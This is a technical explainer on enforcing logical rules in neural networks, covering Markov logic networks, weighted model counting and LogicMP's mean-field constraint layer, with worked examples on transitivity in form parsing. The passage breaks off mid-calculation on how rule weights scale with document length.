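# Logical constraints in neural networks through mean-field inference over Markov logic networks

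## Rules, predictions and Markov logic: the terms needed

A constraint layer is a final stage of a neural network that changes the network's predictions to fit given rules. Such layers exist because a network usually predicts each output separately, so its predictions can contradict one another. They belong to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic logic. One kind of constraint layer treats the network's scores as evidence in a Markov logic network, which is a set of weighted logical rules, and adjusts the predictions using an approximate method called mean-field inference.

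Software that reads scanned forms uses a text recogniser to turn the page into tokens, roughly words with a position on the page. A network then groups the tokens into blocks such as a question, an answer or a header. In an example from *LogicMP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the tokens of the date "February 25, 1998" belong in one answer block. The network predicts, for every pair of tokens, whether the two share a block. If it predicts yes for "February" and "25", yes for "25" and "1998", and no for "February" and "1998", no grouping can fit all three predictions, because if a and b share a block, and b and c share a block, then a and c share it too. This property is called transitivity.

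### Why separate scores can contradict each other

A network computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. A logit can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into positive probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For a yes-or-no question with a logit of z for yes and 0 for no, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z). Logits of 2.2, 2.2 and −0.4 for the three pairs in the date become probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40. With a cut-off of one half, the answers are yes, yes and no.

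The same network produces all three logits after processing the whole page, so training can push it towards scores that mostly agree. According to Xu and colleagues, the difficulty is that this interaction stays implicit in the middle layers. The final step does not compare the scores with each other.

If the outputs are independent of each other given the page, the probability of a full set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. The contradictory answer gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.49, which makes it the most probable of the eight combinations. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a product gives zero probability to every forbidden combination only if it fixes some outputs at exactly 0 or 1 and those outputs alone guarantee the rule. For the date, the network would have to be certain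 that the first two tokens are apart, that the last two are apart, or that "February" and "1998" are together.

Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on at once. A model that treats the lamps as independent can satisfy this rule only by giving one of them zero probability of being on. It therefore cannot represent an even split between "only red" and "only green", which may be the sensible belief when the image is blurred.

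The brute-force alternative to independent predictions is a single softmax over all combinations of answers. Three pairs have eight combinations. A form with 512 tokens has 262,144 ordered pairs and therefore 2^262,144 combinations, a number with nearly 79,000 digits. But independence is a modelling choice, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They name Markov logic among the frameworks that represent outputs jointly. Markov logic does this compactly by using logical rules to describe which answers go together.

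### Predicates, groundings and clauses

In first-order logic, a statement can be about particular objects or, by using variables, about all objects at once. A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of given objects. The only predicate needed here is C(a,b), which means "tokens a and b are in the same block". A predicate applied to particular tokens, such as C(February, 25), is a ground atom, and each ground atom is one true-or-false variable for the network to predict. A possible world assigns true or false to every ground atom. For the form, a world is a completed grid of yes and no answers.

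The transitivity rule reads, for all a, b and c:

C(a,b) ∧ C(b,c) ⇒ C(a,c)

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. Replacing the variables in a rule with particular tokens produces a grounding of the rule, for instance C(February, 25) ∧ C(25, 1998) ⇒ C(February, 1998). For 512 tokens, Xu and colleagues count 134 million (512 cubed) groundings of the rule.

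The same rule can take the form of a clause, a statement that at least one of several atoms or negated atoms is true. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", it becomes:

¬C(a,b) ∨ ¬C(b,c) ∨ C(a,c)

Either a and b are apart, or b and c are apart, or a and c are together. Any one of the three parts must hold if the other two fail, so the single clause is equivalent to each of three implications:

- C(a,b) ∧ C(b,c) ⇒ C(a,c)
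- C(a,b) ∧ ¬C(a,c) ⇒ ¬C(b,c)
- C(b,c) ∧ ¬C(a,c) ⇒ ¬C(a,b)

A constraint layer given yes, yes and no for the date can restore consistency by changing the no to a yes, but it can equally well change one of the yeses to a no and split the date. Logic alone does not determine which prediction was wrong, so the layer has to use the strength of the evidence for each.

Transitivity is also a weak constraint. A network that predicted "no" for every pair of tokens would satisfy all 134 million groundings and be useless. Xu and colleagues impose only transitivity, but a proper division into blocks also requires that every token share a block with itself and that C(a,b) always equal C(b,a).

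### Weighted rules

Read strictly, first-order rules are hard constraints, so a world that breaks even one grounding is impossible. This works for transitivity on a form, which has no exceptions, but it is a poor fit for most knowledge. Few interesting rules always hold, and if a strict rule set contains a contradiction, every statement follows from it.

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, proposed to soften the constraints. They attach a number, the weight, to each rule, so that a world that breaks a rule becomes less probable without becoming impossible. A Markov logic network is such a set of rules with weights. Together with a finite list of objects it gives every possible world x the probability

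P(x) = (1/Z) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) )

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ(x) is the number of its groundings that are true in x. Z is the sum of the exponential over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. All groundings of a rule share its weight, so the same network applies to a form with 40 tokens or with 500.

Richardson and Domingos illustrate the idea with friendship and smoking. In the table, Fr, Sm and Ca stand for being friends, smoking and having cancer, ∃ means "there is some", and ⇔ means both sides are true or both are false.

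| Rule in words | First-order form | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of friends are friends | Fr(x,y) ∧ Fr(y,z) ⇒ Fr(x,z) | 0.7 |
| Friendless people smoke | ¬∃y Fr(x,y) ⇒ Sm(x) | 2.3 |
| Smoking causes cancer | Sm(x) ⇒ Ca(x) | 1.5 |
| Two friends both smoke or neither does | Fr(x,y) ⇒ (Sm(x) ⇔ Sm(y)) | 1.1 for each of its two clauses |

None of these rules holds for all people, but each is still informative. The rule that friendless people smoke has a weight of 2.3, and e^2.3 is about 10, so each friendless non-smoker makes a world about ten times less probable, other things being equal. The rule about friends of friends is transitivity again, here as a loose tendency. Its weight of 0.7 means each broken grounding roughly halves a world's probability.

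*Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* (Domingos and Lowd, 2019) works out a very small case with abstract predicates. The version here uses only the rule that smoking causes cancer, with its weight of 1.5, and one person, Anna. There are four possible worlds. The one in which Anna smokes and has no cancer breaks the rule and has probability 1/(3e^1.5 + 1), about 0.07. The other three have probability 0.31 each. If Anna smokes, her probability of cancer is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 0.82. A weight of 5 would raise it to 0.993.

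As the weight goes to infinity, the figure approaches 1 and the probability of the world that breaks the rule approaches zero, so the rule becomes a hard constraint. Richardson and Domingos prove more generally that, as equal weights on a consistent set of rules grow without bound, all worlds that satisfy the rules become equally probable and all others become impossible.

A rule with a finite weight is a soft constraint, so other evidence can outweigh it. Suppose the model also contains two one-atom rules, "Anna smokes" and "Anna does not have cancer", each with a weight of 3. The world that breaks the smoking rule satisfies both of these, so its total weight is 6. The next most probable worlds each have a total of 4.5, with 3 from a one-atom rule and 1.5 from the smoking rule. The rule-breaking world is therefore the most probable, with a probability of 0.69. A neural network's scores can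 enter a Markov logic network in the same way, as evidence about single atoms.

The effect of a rule's weight on probability depends on the other rules and on the size of the document. Richardson and Domingos describe the weight as the log-odds between a world where the rule holds and one where it fails, but only if nothing else changes, and that is rarely possible when rules share atoms. On a form with 512 tokens, each ground atom C(a,b) appears in about 1,500 groundings of the transitivity rule. Changing one atom's truth value can satisfy or violate many of these groundings at once, so the same weight can have a much stronger effect on a long document than on a short one.

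### Marginals and most probable worlds

There are two common ways to get an answer out of a distribution over worlds. One is to compute marginals. The marginal of a ground atom is the probability that it is true, which is the total probability of all worlds in which it is true. In Anna's four-world example, before anything is known about her, the marginal is 0.62 for cancer and 0.38 for smoking. Without the rule, both would be 0.5. The rule lowers the probability of smoking because its clause also means that no cancer implies no smoking.

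The other way is to look for the most probable world, the single complete assignment with the highest probability.

The most probable world and the thresholded marginals can disagree, even under a hard constraint. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the whole date being one block, 0.3 to "February 25" being separate from "1998", and 0.3 to "February" being separate from "25, 1998". All three groupings respect transitivity, and the most probable is the undivided date. But the marginal probability of being in the same block is 0.7 for "February" and "25", 0.7 for "25" and "1998", and 0.4 for "February" and "1998". A threshold of one half therefore joins the first two pairs but separates the third, which violates transitivity.

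LogicMP, the constraint layer that Xu and colleagues built, outputs approximate marginals. Exact marginals take too much computation for a rule like transitivity, which has three variables. Tóth, Kuang and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* that efficient exact methods exist for rules with two variables, but none is known for the general problem with three.

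### Accuracy and four kinds of control

The value of a layer of this kind depends on whether it improves the predictions and whether it makes the system's behaviour controllable. Higher accuracy does not show that the behaviour is controllable, partly because "controllable" has at least four meanings, and a system can satisfy one without the others.

In the simplest sense, satisfying a constraint means that the outputs obey the rule. The natural measure is the violation rate, the share of outputs or groundings that break the rule. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Penalties during training encourage compliance, since they can be traded off against other goals. An explicit decision stage can enforce it by checking, repairing or rejecting an output before anyone uses it. A Markov logic layer with finite weights falls between the two because it acts on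 every output at prediction time, as a decision stage does, but still permits trade-offs.

Control can also mean that behaviour stays steady when inputs change, for example when the form is a bad photocopy or has a layout absent from the training data. Marra and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that explicit rules help here, with encouraging results in structured settings such as adding numbers longer than those seen in training. They expect the benefit to depend on whether the rules still hold in the new setting. Transitivity holds on any form, but the link between friendship and smoking might not carry over to another population.

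A user may care more about whether changing the rule changes the behaviour as expected. Someone who adds the rule that tokens in different columns never share a block expects predictions across columns to change and the rest to stay roughly the same. But ground atoms depend on one another, so the edit may affect other predictions too. Marra and colleagues also describe a more local intervention, in which a user traces a prediction back to the symbols that produced it and corrects a wrong symbol by hand.

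Finally, an auditor or other outsider may need to check all this independently of the developer. Written rules and visible weights help, but any guarantee holds only relative to the formal specification, and it protects the user only if the symbols mean what the user thinks they mean. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A model can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still stop correctly every time. But if someone reuses its concepts in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights, the vehicle could fail to stop for pedestrians even though its rules are correct. An auditor of the form reader has the same problem with C(a,b). The auditor can inspect the rule, but only tests on real forms can establish whether the network's C tracks blocks on the page.

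## Joining a neural network to a Markov logic network

Xu and colleagues put the network's scores and the rules into a single probability distribution over possible worlds:

p(v | O) ∝ exp( Σᵢ φᵤ(vᵢ) + Σ_f w_f Σ_g φ_f(v_g) )

O is the observed page and any facts already known, and v assigns true or false to every remaining ground atom. The unary potential φᵤ(vᵢ) is the score for atom i having the value vᵢ. The second term is the exponent of the Markov logic formula, where w_f is the weight of rule f and φ_f(v_g) is 1 if the rule's grounding g is true in v and 0 otherwise. The formula uses ∝ because it omits the division by Z.

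The neural network supplies the unary term, whose potentials differ from one pair of tokens to the next and depend on the image. A plain Markov logic network can also contain one-atom rules, but all groundings of such a rule share one weight, so "two tokens share a block" would count equally for every pair. In the form reader, a pretrained network called LayoutLM uses both the text and the page image to turn each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Two further layers make a row version and a column version of each vector. The unary potential for C(a,b) being true is the dot product of a's row vector and b's column vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

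If all rule weights are zero, the exponential splits into one factor per atom, and each marginal is the sigmoid of that atom's score. The model is then the ordinary network with independent outputs. The form reader has one rule, so the joint model adds one parameter.

### A case small enough to solve exactly

Suppose the network gives the atoms x = C(a,b) and y = C(b,c) a logit of 2 each and z = C(a,c) a logit of −1, and the only grounding is x ∧ y ⇒ z. The score of each of the eight worlds is the sum of 2 if x is true, 2 if y is true, −1 if z is true, and the rule weight if the grounding holds.

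| x, y, z | Score from the network | Grounding holds? | Probability without the rule | With weight 2 | With a hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 0 | yes | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| no, no, yes | −1 | yes | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | yes | 0.077 | 0.151 | 0.177 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | yes | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | yes | 0.077 | 0.151 | 0.177 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | yes | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.065 |
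| yes, yes, no | 4 | no | 0.567 | 0.151 | 0 |
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | yes | 0.209 | 0.409 | 0.482 |

At weight 2, the exponentials of the eight total scores add up to Z = 362.5. The all-yes world has a total score of 5, so its probability is e⁵/362.5 ≈ 0.409.

An atom's marginal is the sum of the rows in which it is true. Without the rule, the marginals are 0.88 for x, 0.88 for y and 0.27 for z. With weight 2 they become 0.77, 0.77 and 0.53, and with a hard rule 0.72, 0.72 and 0.62. The rule moves z the most because the network's evidence about z was the weakest. It also lowers x and y, since the clause is also satisfied if either of them is false.

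With weight 2, the forbidden combination still has a probability of 0.15, down from 0.57. The weight needed to correct the answer also depends on how the system reads it out. The all-yes world is the most probable above a weight of 1, but the marginal probability of z passes one half only at a weight of about 1.7. Between those weights, a system that picks the most probable world satisfies the rule, while one that thresholds the marginals still outputs yes, yes and no.

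### Why the sum over worlds does not scale

The full transitivity rule on three tokens has 9 ground atoms, 27 groundings and 512 worlds. Eight tokens have 2^64 worlds, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years. On a form with 512 tokens, scoring one world is still feasible because it takes a single pass through the 134 million groundings, but computing Z is not, because Z is a sum over all 2^262,144 worlds.

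Z can also be computed without listing every world, a task researchers study as weighted first-order model counting. A model of a sentence is a world in which the sentence is true. Each atom has one weight for being true and another for being false, the weight of a world is the product of its atoms' weights, and the weighted count is the total weight of all models. *Understanding the Complexity of Lifted Inference and Asymmetric Weighted Model Counting* (Gribkoff, Van den Broeck and Suciu, 2014) shows how to translate a Markov logic network into this form. For the example above, the translation adds an atom F that is true exactly when x ∧ y ⇒ z is true. F, x and y each have weight e² when true, z has weight e⁻¹ when true, and every atom has weight 1 when false. The weighted count is 362.5, the same Z as before. Requiring z to be true gives a count of 191.3, and dividing this by 362.5 gives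 the marginal probability of z, 0.53.

The difficulty of counting is usually described using the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, where checking one proposed solution is fast. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Computing Z for an arbitrary Markov network is #P-complete, according to Domingos and Lowd, although it is fast when the links between variables form a tree or something close to one.

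### Which rules stay tractable

A constraint layer applies a fixed rule to documents of varying length, so it is useful to know how computation time grows with the number of objects. This growth depends heavily on whether all atoms of a predicate share the same weight. Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* with the clause R(x) ∨ S(x,y) ∨ T(y), which must hold for all x and y.

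Suppose there are n objects, of which k lack property R and m lack property T. S must be true for the k·m pairs that combine an object lacking R with one lacking T. The other n² − km S-atoms are free, so they can be set in 2^(n² − km) ways. Multiplying by the number of ways to choose the k and the m objects, and summing over all k and m, gives the exact count. For 100 objects the sum has 10,201 terms, while the number of worlds is 2^10,200. The same sum can include weights if all atoms of a predicate share the same weight, because then it does not matter which k objects lack R. If every atom has its own weight, the choice of objects matters and the problem becomes #P-hard.

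Most positive results concern the easier case of shared weights, where weights are attached to predicates and not to individual atoms, as in the definition in *Faster Lifting for Ordered Domains with Predecessor Relations* (2025). Under that restriction, every sentence with at most two variables has a fast exact method, while Beame and colleagues prove that some sentence with three variables is #P₁-complete. (#P₁ is the counterpart of #P for problems whose only input is a number, here the number of objects.) *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic* (2018) classifies formulas by their quantifiers, the "for all" and "there is" at the front of a formula. Counting is always fast with fewer than three quantifiers, but every pattern of three or more includes at least one #P₁-complete formula. Some formulas with more variables are still easy, and Beame and colleagues give a fast method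 for one with four.

Later work has made counting tractable for more sentences by building particular relations into the logic. Tóth and colleagues allow two-variable sentences to include statements such as "exactly three" and one relation that puts all objects in a line, such as "older than". Counting remains fast, even though such an order is itself transitive and ordinary first-order logic needs three variables to define it. With two independent orders, the problem is #P₁-hard again. Other groups have found fast methods for relations that form a tree or contain no cycles.

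None of this helps the form reader, because its network gives each pair of tokens a different score. Xu and colleagues say that counting for the transitivity rule is #P-complete, citing a theorem by Dalvi and Suciu. That theorem covers formulas without negation, and the extension by Gribkoff and colleagues covers a class of formulas with two variables. The transitivity rule has three variables and two negated atoms, so neither result applies to it directly.

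A short argument still leads to their conclusion that exact counting is intractable, at least when transitivity is a hard constraint, because the clause R(x) ∨ S(x,y) ∨ T(y) is a special case of transitivity. Take one token b, tokens a₁ to aₙ and tokens c₁ to cₙ. Let R(i) mean that aᵢ and b are apart, T(j) that b and cⱼ are apart, and S(i,j) that aᵢ and cⱼ are together. Give every other atom a weight of zero for being true. The grounding ¬C(aᵢ,b) ∨ ¬C(b,cⱼ) ∨ C(aᵢ,cⱼ) is then the clause that Beame and colleagues list as #P-hard, and all other groundings hold automatically. A fast exact method for transitivity with arbitrary scores would therefore solve a #P-hard problem. This is a worst-case result, so the scores from a particular form could be easier to handle.

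### Compiling the transitivity rule

Some exact methods compile the rule before they see any scores. They turn the grounded formula into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes the weighted count in one pass. Once the circuit exists, it accepts a different weight for every atom and works for every form with the same number of tokens. Circuit-based constraint layers depend on this property. Xu and colleagues measured how long the compiler PySDD takes to build the circuit for transitivity:

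| Tokens | Atoms | Groundings | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 0.38 s |
| 6 | 36 | 216 | 11.1 s |
| 7 | 49 | 343 | 135.7 s |
| 8 | 64 | 512 | 6,419 s (1.78 hours) |
| 9 | 81 | 729 | over 24 hours |

Each extra token multiplies the time by 12 to 47. These figures come from one compiler and a wasteful encoding that treats C(a,b) and C(b,a) as separate atoms. With one atom per unordered pair, eight tokens would need 28 atoms instead of 64. That might extend the limit by a few tokens, but a 512-token form would still have 130,816 atoms.

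### Older approximate methods

Markov logic systems have long used approximations when exact inference is too slow. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) estimates marginals from a random walk through the worlds. Gibbs sampling, its simplest version, repeatedly picks an atom and redraws its value at random given the current values of the others. The fraction of time an atom is true estimates its marginal. One sweep over a 512-token form takes 262,144 draws, largely one after another, and the walk must restart for each new form and after each network update in training. Standard training also relies on derivatives, and the result of a random draw has no useful derivative with respect to the scores.

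Strong rules make it harder for the walk to move between worlds. Suppose transitivity is a hard constraint on three tokens in every direction, and the walk is in the world where all three are together. Changing any one of the three pairwise answers leaves two yeses and a no, which the rule forbids, so the walk can never leave. If the rule has a large finite weight instead, the walk rarely leaves.

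The choice of approximate inference method can matter as much as the choice of rules. In *Inference in Relational Neural Machines* (2020), Marra, Diligenti and colleagues tried a version of Gibbs sampling on an earlier joint model of the same kind. Their network classified handwritten digits, and a soft rule favored consecutive digits for linked images. The network alone was 78% accurate. Sampling raised accuracy to 100% when all the links obeyed the rule, but lowered it to 28% when 90% of them broke it. Accuracy stayed at 78% on the same noisy links with a different approximation, which relaxes true and false to values between 0 and 1 and searches for the best world by following the gradient.

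MC-SAT is a form of MCMC designed for strong rules. At each step it randomly selects some of the currently true groundings, then uses a satisfiability solver to find a new world in which they all remain true. It can change many atoms at once and so escape the trap above. Its guarantee depends on the solver choosing uniformly among all such worlds. As Beame and colleagues point out, implementations use SampleSAT, which does not guarantee this, and the estimates are highly inaccurate in several known examples. Inside a network, MC-SAT would also require a discrete search for every input, again without derivatives.

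Belief propagation replaces random draws with repeated numerical updates. Each grounding sends each of its atoms a message, a number for how strongly the grounding favours "true" given the current estimates for its other atoms. Each atom combines its incoming messages with its own score and sends updated messages back. The result is exact if the links form a tree, but transitivity creates many interconnected loops. Evidence can return to its source through these loops and be counted more than once, and the updates may never settle. Belief propagation suits a neural network better than sampling does because its updates are smooth functions of the scores. But it needs separate messages for every grounding, about 400 million in each direction per round on a 512-token form.

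Lifted inference avoids this repetition by treating interchangeable atoms as a group, as the sum over k and m did above. Domingos and Lowd report that, in favourable cases, reasoning about millions of objects takes no longer than reasoning about hundreds. Evidence about individual objects splits these groups. If a neural network scores every pair differently, each atom ends up in its own group, and lifted belief propagation does the same work as ordinary belief propagation.

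Some lifted methods accept a separate weight for every atom, but only for some rules. The algorithm of Gribkoff and colleagues handles the pair "anyone who follows someone tweets" and "everybody follows the leader" in polynomial time, whatever the individual probabilities. The algorithm needs a variable that occurs in every atom of a clause to split a problem into independent parts, one per object. Transitivity has no such variable, since a is missing from C(b,c), b from C(a,c) and c from C(a,b).

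All groundings of a rule have the same form and the same weight, even when the scores are uneven. Xu and colleagues use this regularity with mean-field inference, an approximation that keeps a single probability for each atom.

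## The mean-field approximation, worked by hand

Mean-field inference replaces the joint distribution p with a product of separate marginals, Q(v) = Q₁(v₁) · Q₂(v₂) · Q₃(v₃) · …, and searches for the product closest to p. Qᵢ(vᵢ) is the approximate probability that atom i has the value vᵢ. Specifying Q takes one number per atom instead of one per world.

Unlike a plain network's independent outputs, these marginals take account of the rules and of each other. Mean-field inference measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

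KL(Q‖p) = Σ_v Q(v) log( Q(v) / p(v) )

This is zero if Q and p are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a world that p rules out. Swapping Q and p gives a different measure, KL(p‖Q), which is smallest when Q has the exact marginals. It would be the better target, but minimizing it requires computing those marginals, which mean-field inference is meant to avoid.

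### Deriving the update

The logarithm of p(v) is the total score of world v minus log Z. Substituting this into the definition gives

KL(Q‖p) = Σᵢ E[log Qᵢ(vᵢ)] − Σᵢ E[φᵤ(vᵢ)] − Σ_f w_f Σ_g E[φ_f(v_g)] + log Z

where E is an average over worlds drawn from Q. The intractable term, log Z, does not depend on Q, so the search for the best Q can ignore it. The other terms are easy to compute because Q is a product. The probability that a grounding of transitivity fails, for instance, is the marginal of C(a,b) times the marginal of C(b,c) times one minus the marginal of C(a,c).

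Xu and colleagues then hold every marginal fixed except Qᵢ. The terms that contain Qᵢ are

Σ Qᵢ(vᵢ) log Qᵢ(vᵢ) − Σ Qᵢ(vᵢ) Sᵢ(vᵢ)

with both sums over the two values of vᵢ. Sᵢ(vᵢ) is the unary potential φᵤ(vᵢ) plus, for each grounding that contains atom i, the rule weight times the probability that the grounding holds when atom i has the value vᵢ. The other atoms in the grounding follow their current marginals.

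The two probabilities in Qᵢ must add up to one, and a Lagrange multiplier λ imposes this condition. Setting the derivative with respect to Qᵢ(vᵢ) to zero gives log Qᵢ(vᵢ) + 1 − Sᵢ(vᵢ) + λ = 0, and therefore

Qᵢ(vᵢ) = exp( Sᵢ(vᵢ) ) / Zᵢ

Zᵢ sums over only two values, true and false. The new marginal is a softmax of the network's score plus the weighted expected number of satisfied groundings. Each marginal depends on the others, so the calculation repeats until the values stop changing.

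The update becomes simple for the three-atom example, where x and y have logits of 2, z has a logit of −1, and the grounding is x ∧ y ⇒ z. If z is true, the grounding certainly holds. If z is false, it fails with probability Q(x)Q(y), where Q(x) is short for the current probability that x is true. The difference between the two cases, times the weight w, is added to z's logit. The same reasoning for x and y gives:

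- logit of z = −1 + w · Q(x) · Q(y)
- logit of x = 2 − w · Q(y) · (1 − Q(z))
- logit of y = 2 − w · Q(x) · (1 − Q(z))

The rule raises z to the extent that x and y are both probable. It lowers x to the extent that y is probable and z is not.

### The example at weight 2

The algorithm of Xu and colleagues starts from the network's own marginals and updates all atoms at once. The table shows these steps for a weight of 2. The figures for the three-atom example, here and below, were calculated for this report.

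| Step | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Limit | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The exact marginals are 0.77, 0.77 and 0.53, so the approximation is good. The KL divergence falls from 0.46 at the start to 0.13 at the limit. The values swing above and below the limit as they converge. At step 2, a cut-off of one half again gives the contradictory answer of yes, yes and no.

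The probabilities of whole worlds are less accurate than the marginals. The product gives the violating world a probability of 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.44, or 0.27, while the exact value is 0.15. The all-yes world gets 0.35 instead of 0.41. In the exact distribution, z is much more likely to be true when x and y are both true, and a product cannot represent that dependence.

### From repeated updates to network layers

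Every operation in the update is smooth, so a network can include the whole calculation and training can backpropagate through it. Xu and colleagues took this idea from image processing. *Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zheng, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2015) applied it to semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it shows.

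A conditional random field (CRF) is a joint distribution over labels, given an observation such as an image. In the CRF that Zheng and colleagues used, a neural network scores each label for each pixel, and a term for every pair of pixels favours giving both the same label if they are close together or similar in colour. An image has billions of these pairs. Krähenbühl and Koltun (2011), in *Efficient Inference in Fully Connected CRFs with Gaussian Edge Potentials*, had already developed mean-field inference for this kind of model, using fast image filters to combine the contributions of all pixels.

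Zheng and colleagues rewrote one mean-field iteration as a stack of ordinary network layers. Filters first collect the current marginals of similar pixels, and a weighted sum combines the results. A learned table of label compatibilities then converts these into a penalty for each label. The penalty is smaller for neighbouring pixels labelled "person" and "bicycle" than for ones labelled "sky" and "bicycle". Finally, the layers subtract the penalty from the network's original score and apply a softmax. Repeating the stack with the same parameters makes a recurrent neural network, which feeds its output back in as input. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019), a survey of networks built from iterative algorithms, includes this network as an example.

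Training the network and the CRF together made a large difference. On 346 validation images, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 61.3% for the network alone, 63.7% when the CRF corrected the output of an already trained network, and 69.6% when Zheng and colleagues trained the two as one system.

They used five iterations in training and ten afterwards, which was 0.2 percentage points better than using five throughout. Using ten in training as well lowered the result by 0.7 points. They suspect a vanishing gradient, where the training signal weakens as it passes back through many iterations and becomes too weak to teach the first part of the network much. *A False Discovery Rate Control Method Using a Fully Connected Hidden Markov Random Field for Neuroimaging Data* (2025) applies the design to the small volumes that make up a brain scan.

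LogicMP has the same structure, with weighted rule groundings in place of pixel similarity. Each iteration combines the original unary potentials with the latest marginals. Mean-field inference behaves well on images, but it may not behave as well here, because rules can link atoms in ways that pixel similarity does not link pixels.

### Overconfidence under strong rules

The approximation gets worse as the rule gets stronger. The table compares the exact results with the best product of marginals.

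| Rule weight | Exact marginals of x, y, z | Mean-field marginals | Violating world, exact | Violating world, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.53 | 0.79, 0.79, 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.73, 0.73, 0.61 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Infinite (hard rule) | 0.72, 0.72, 0.62 | 0.88, 0.88, 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

With a hard rule, the best product gives z a probability of 1, although the exact value is only 0.62. The KL divergence is infinite unless Q gives the violating world zero probability. By the result of van Krieken and colleagues, a product can do this only if x is certainly false, y is certainly false, or z is certainly true.

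Fixing one of the three atoms at a value that satisfies the rule on its own leaves the other two independent under the exact distribution p. The best Q for each option is therefore p restricted to the worlds where that option holds, and its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the option's exact probability. The divergence is 0.48 for "z is true", which has probability 0.62, and 1.29 for "x is false", which has probability 0.28. Mean-field inference selects "z is true" and gives zero probability to the worlds where z is false, which make up 38% of the exact distribution. The marginals of x and y return to 0.88, their value without the rule.

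This matters to anyone who reads the marginals as confidence levels. For example, a company that sends only answers with confidence below 90% to a human checker would never check z, even though the model it specified gives z a 38% chance of being wrong.

This does not require a hard rule. At a weight of 20, the best product distribution gives z a probability of about 5 in 10 million of being false.

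### Oscillation

Simultaneous updates do not find even this overconfident answer at a weight of 20. At the start, x and y are both probable and z is not, so the rule is probably broken. The first step raises the logit of z from −1 to 14.5 and lowers the logits of x and y from 2 to −10.9. The marginals become 0, 0 and 1 to four decimal places. Now the premise x ∧ y is almost certainly false and z is almost certainly true, so the rule has no effect on any atom. The second step returns all three to the network's original scores:

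(0.88, 0.88, 0.27) → (0, 0, 1) → (0.88, 0.88, 0.27) → (0, 0, 1) → …

The cycle never ends, so the output depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. After an even number, the layer returns the network's original predictions, which violate the rule. After an odd number, the answers satisfy the rule but reverse both of the network's confident predictions. Neither output is the most probable world, in which all three atoms are true.

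This happens because all three atoms change at once in response to the same problem. Raising z, lowering x or lowering y would each have been enough to satisfy the rule, so the combined changes overcorrect.

Updating one atom at a time prevents this. With the other marginals fixed, the KL divergence is a convex function of Qᵢ with a single minimum, and the update sets Qᵢ to that minimum, so no step can increase the divergence. A simultaneous step sets each marginal to the best value given the others' old values, but those values change in the same step. In the cycle above, the KL divergence drops from 10.5 to 4.7 on each odd step and rises back to 10.5 on each even one.

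Plummer, Pati and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference*, found the same contrast in a smaller model with two variables. Where the objective is not jointly convex in the marginals, simultaneous updates can oscillate periodically, but one-at-a-time updates do not. *Stability of Sequential and Parallel Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two simple examples, in which one-at-a-time updates usually converge more slowly but may be more stable.

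One-at-a-time updates can still settle on a poor answer. At a weight of 20, updating z first leads to the best product, (0.88, 0.88, 1.00). If x is updated first, it falls to almost zero, which satisfies the rule, and y and z then stay the same. The result, (0.00, 0.88, 0.27), is a local minimum with a KL divergence of 1.29, compared with 0.48 for the best product. The layer would reject one of the network's two most confident predictions only because x came first in the list.

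Sequential updates, like Gibbs sampling, are slow on a long form because they handle the atoms one at a time, so a graphics processor loses most of its advantage. Xu and colleagues therefore update all atoms together, and their published pseudocode includes nothing to prevent oscillation.

### Which weights are too high

In the three-atom example, simultaneous updates still converge when the weight is 4, but when it is 6 they alternate between roughly (0.88, 0.88, 0.30) and (0.15, 0.15, 0.97).

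The limit can be much lower on a long document because each atom appears in many groundings. Suppose a form has 512 tokens and the network assigns every pair a probability of 0.5, which becomes the starting marginal. Each atom is the conclusion of about 512 groundings of transitivity, each of which raises its logit by a quarter of the rule weight. It is also one of the two premises in about 1,024 groundings, each of which lowers its logit by the same amount. The net change in the logit is −128 times the weight.

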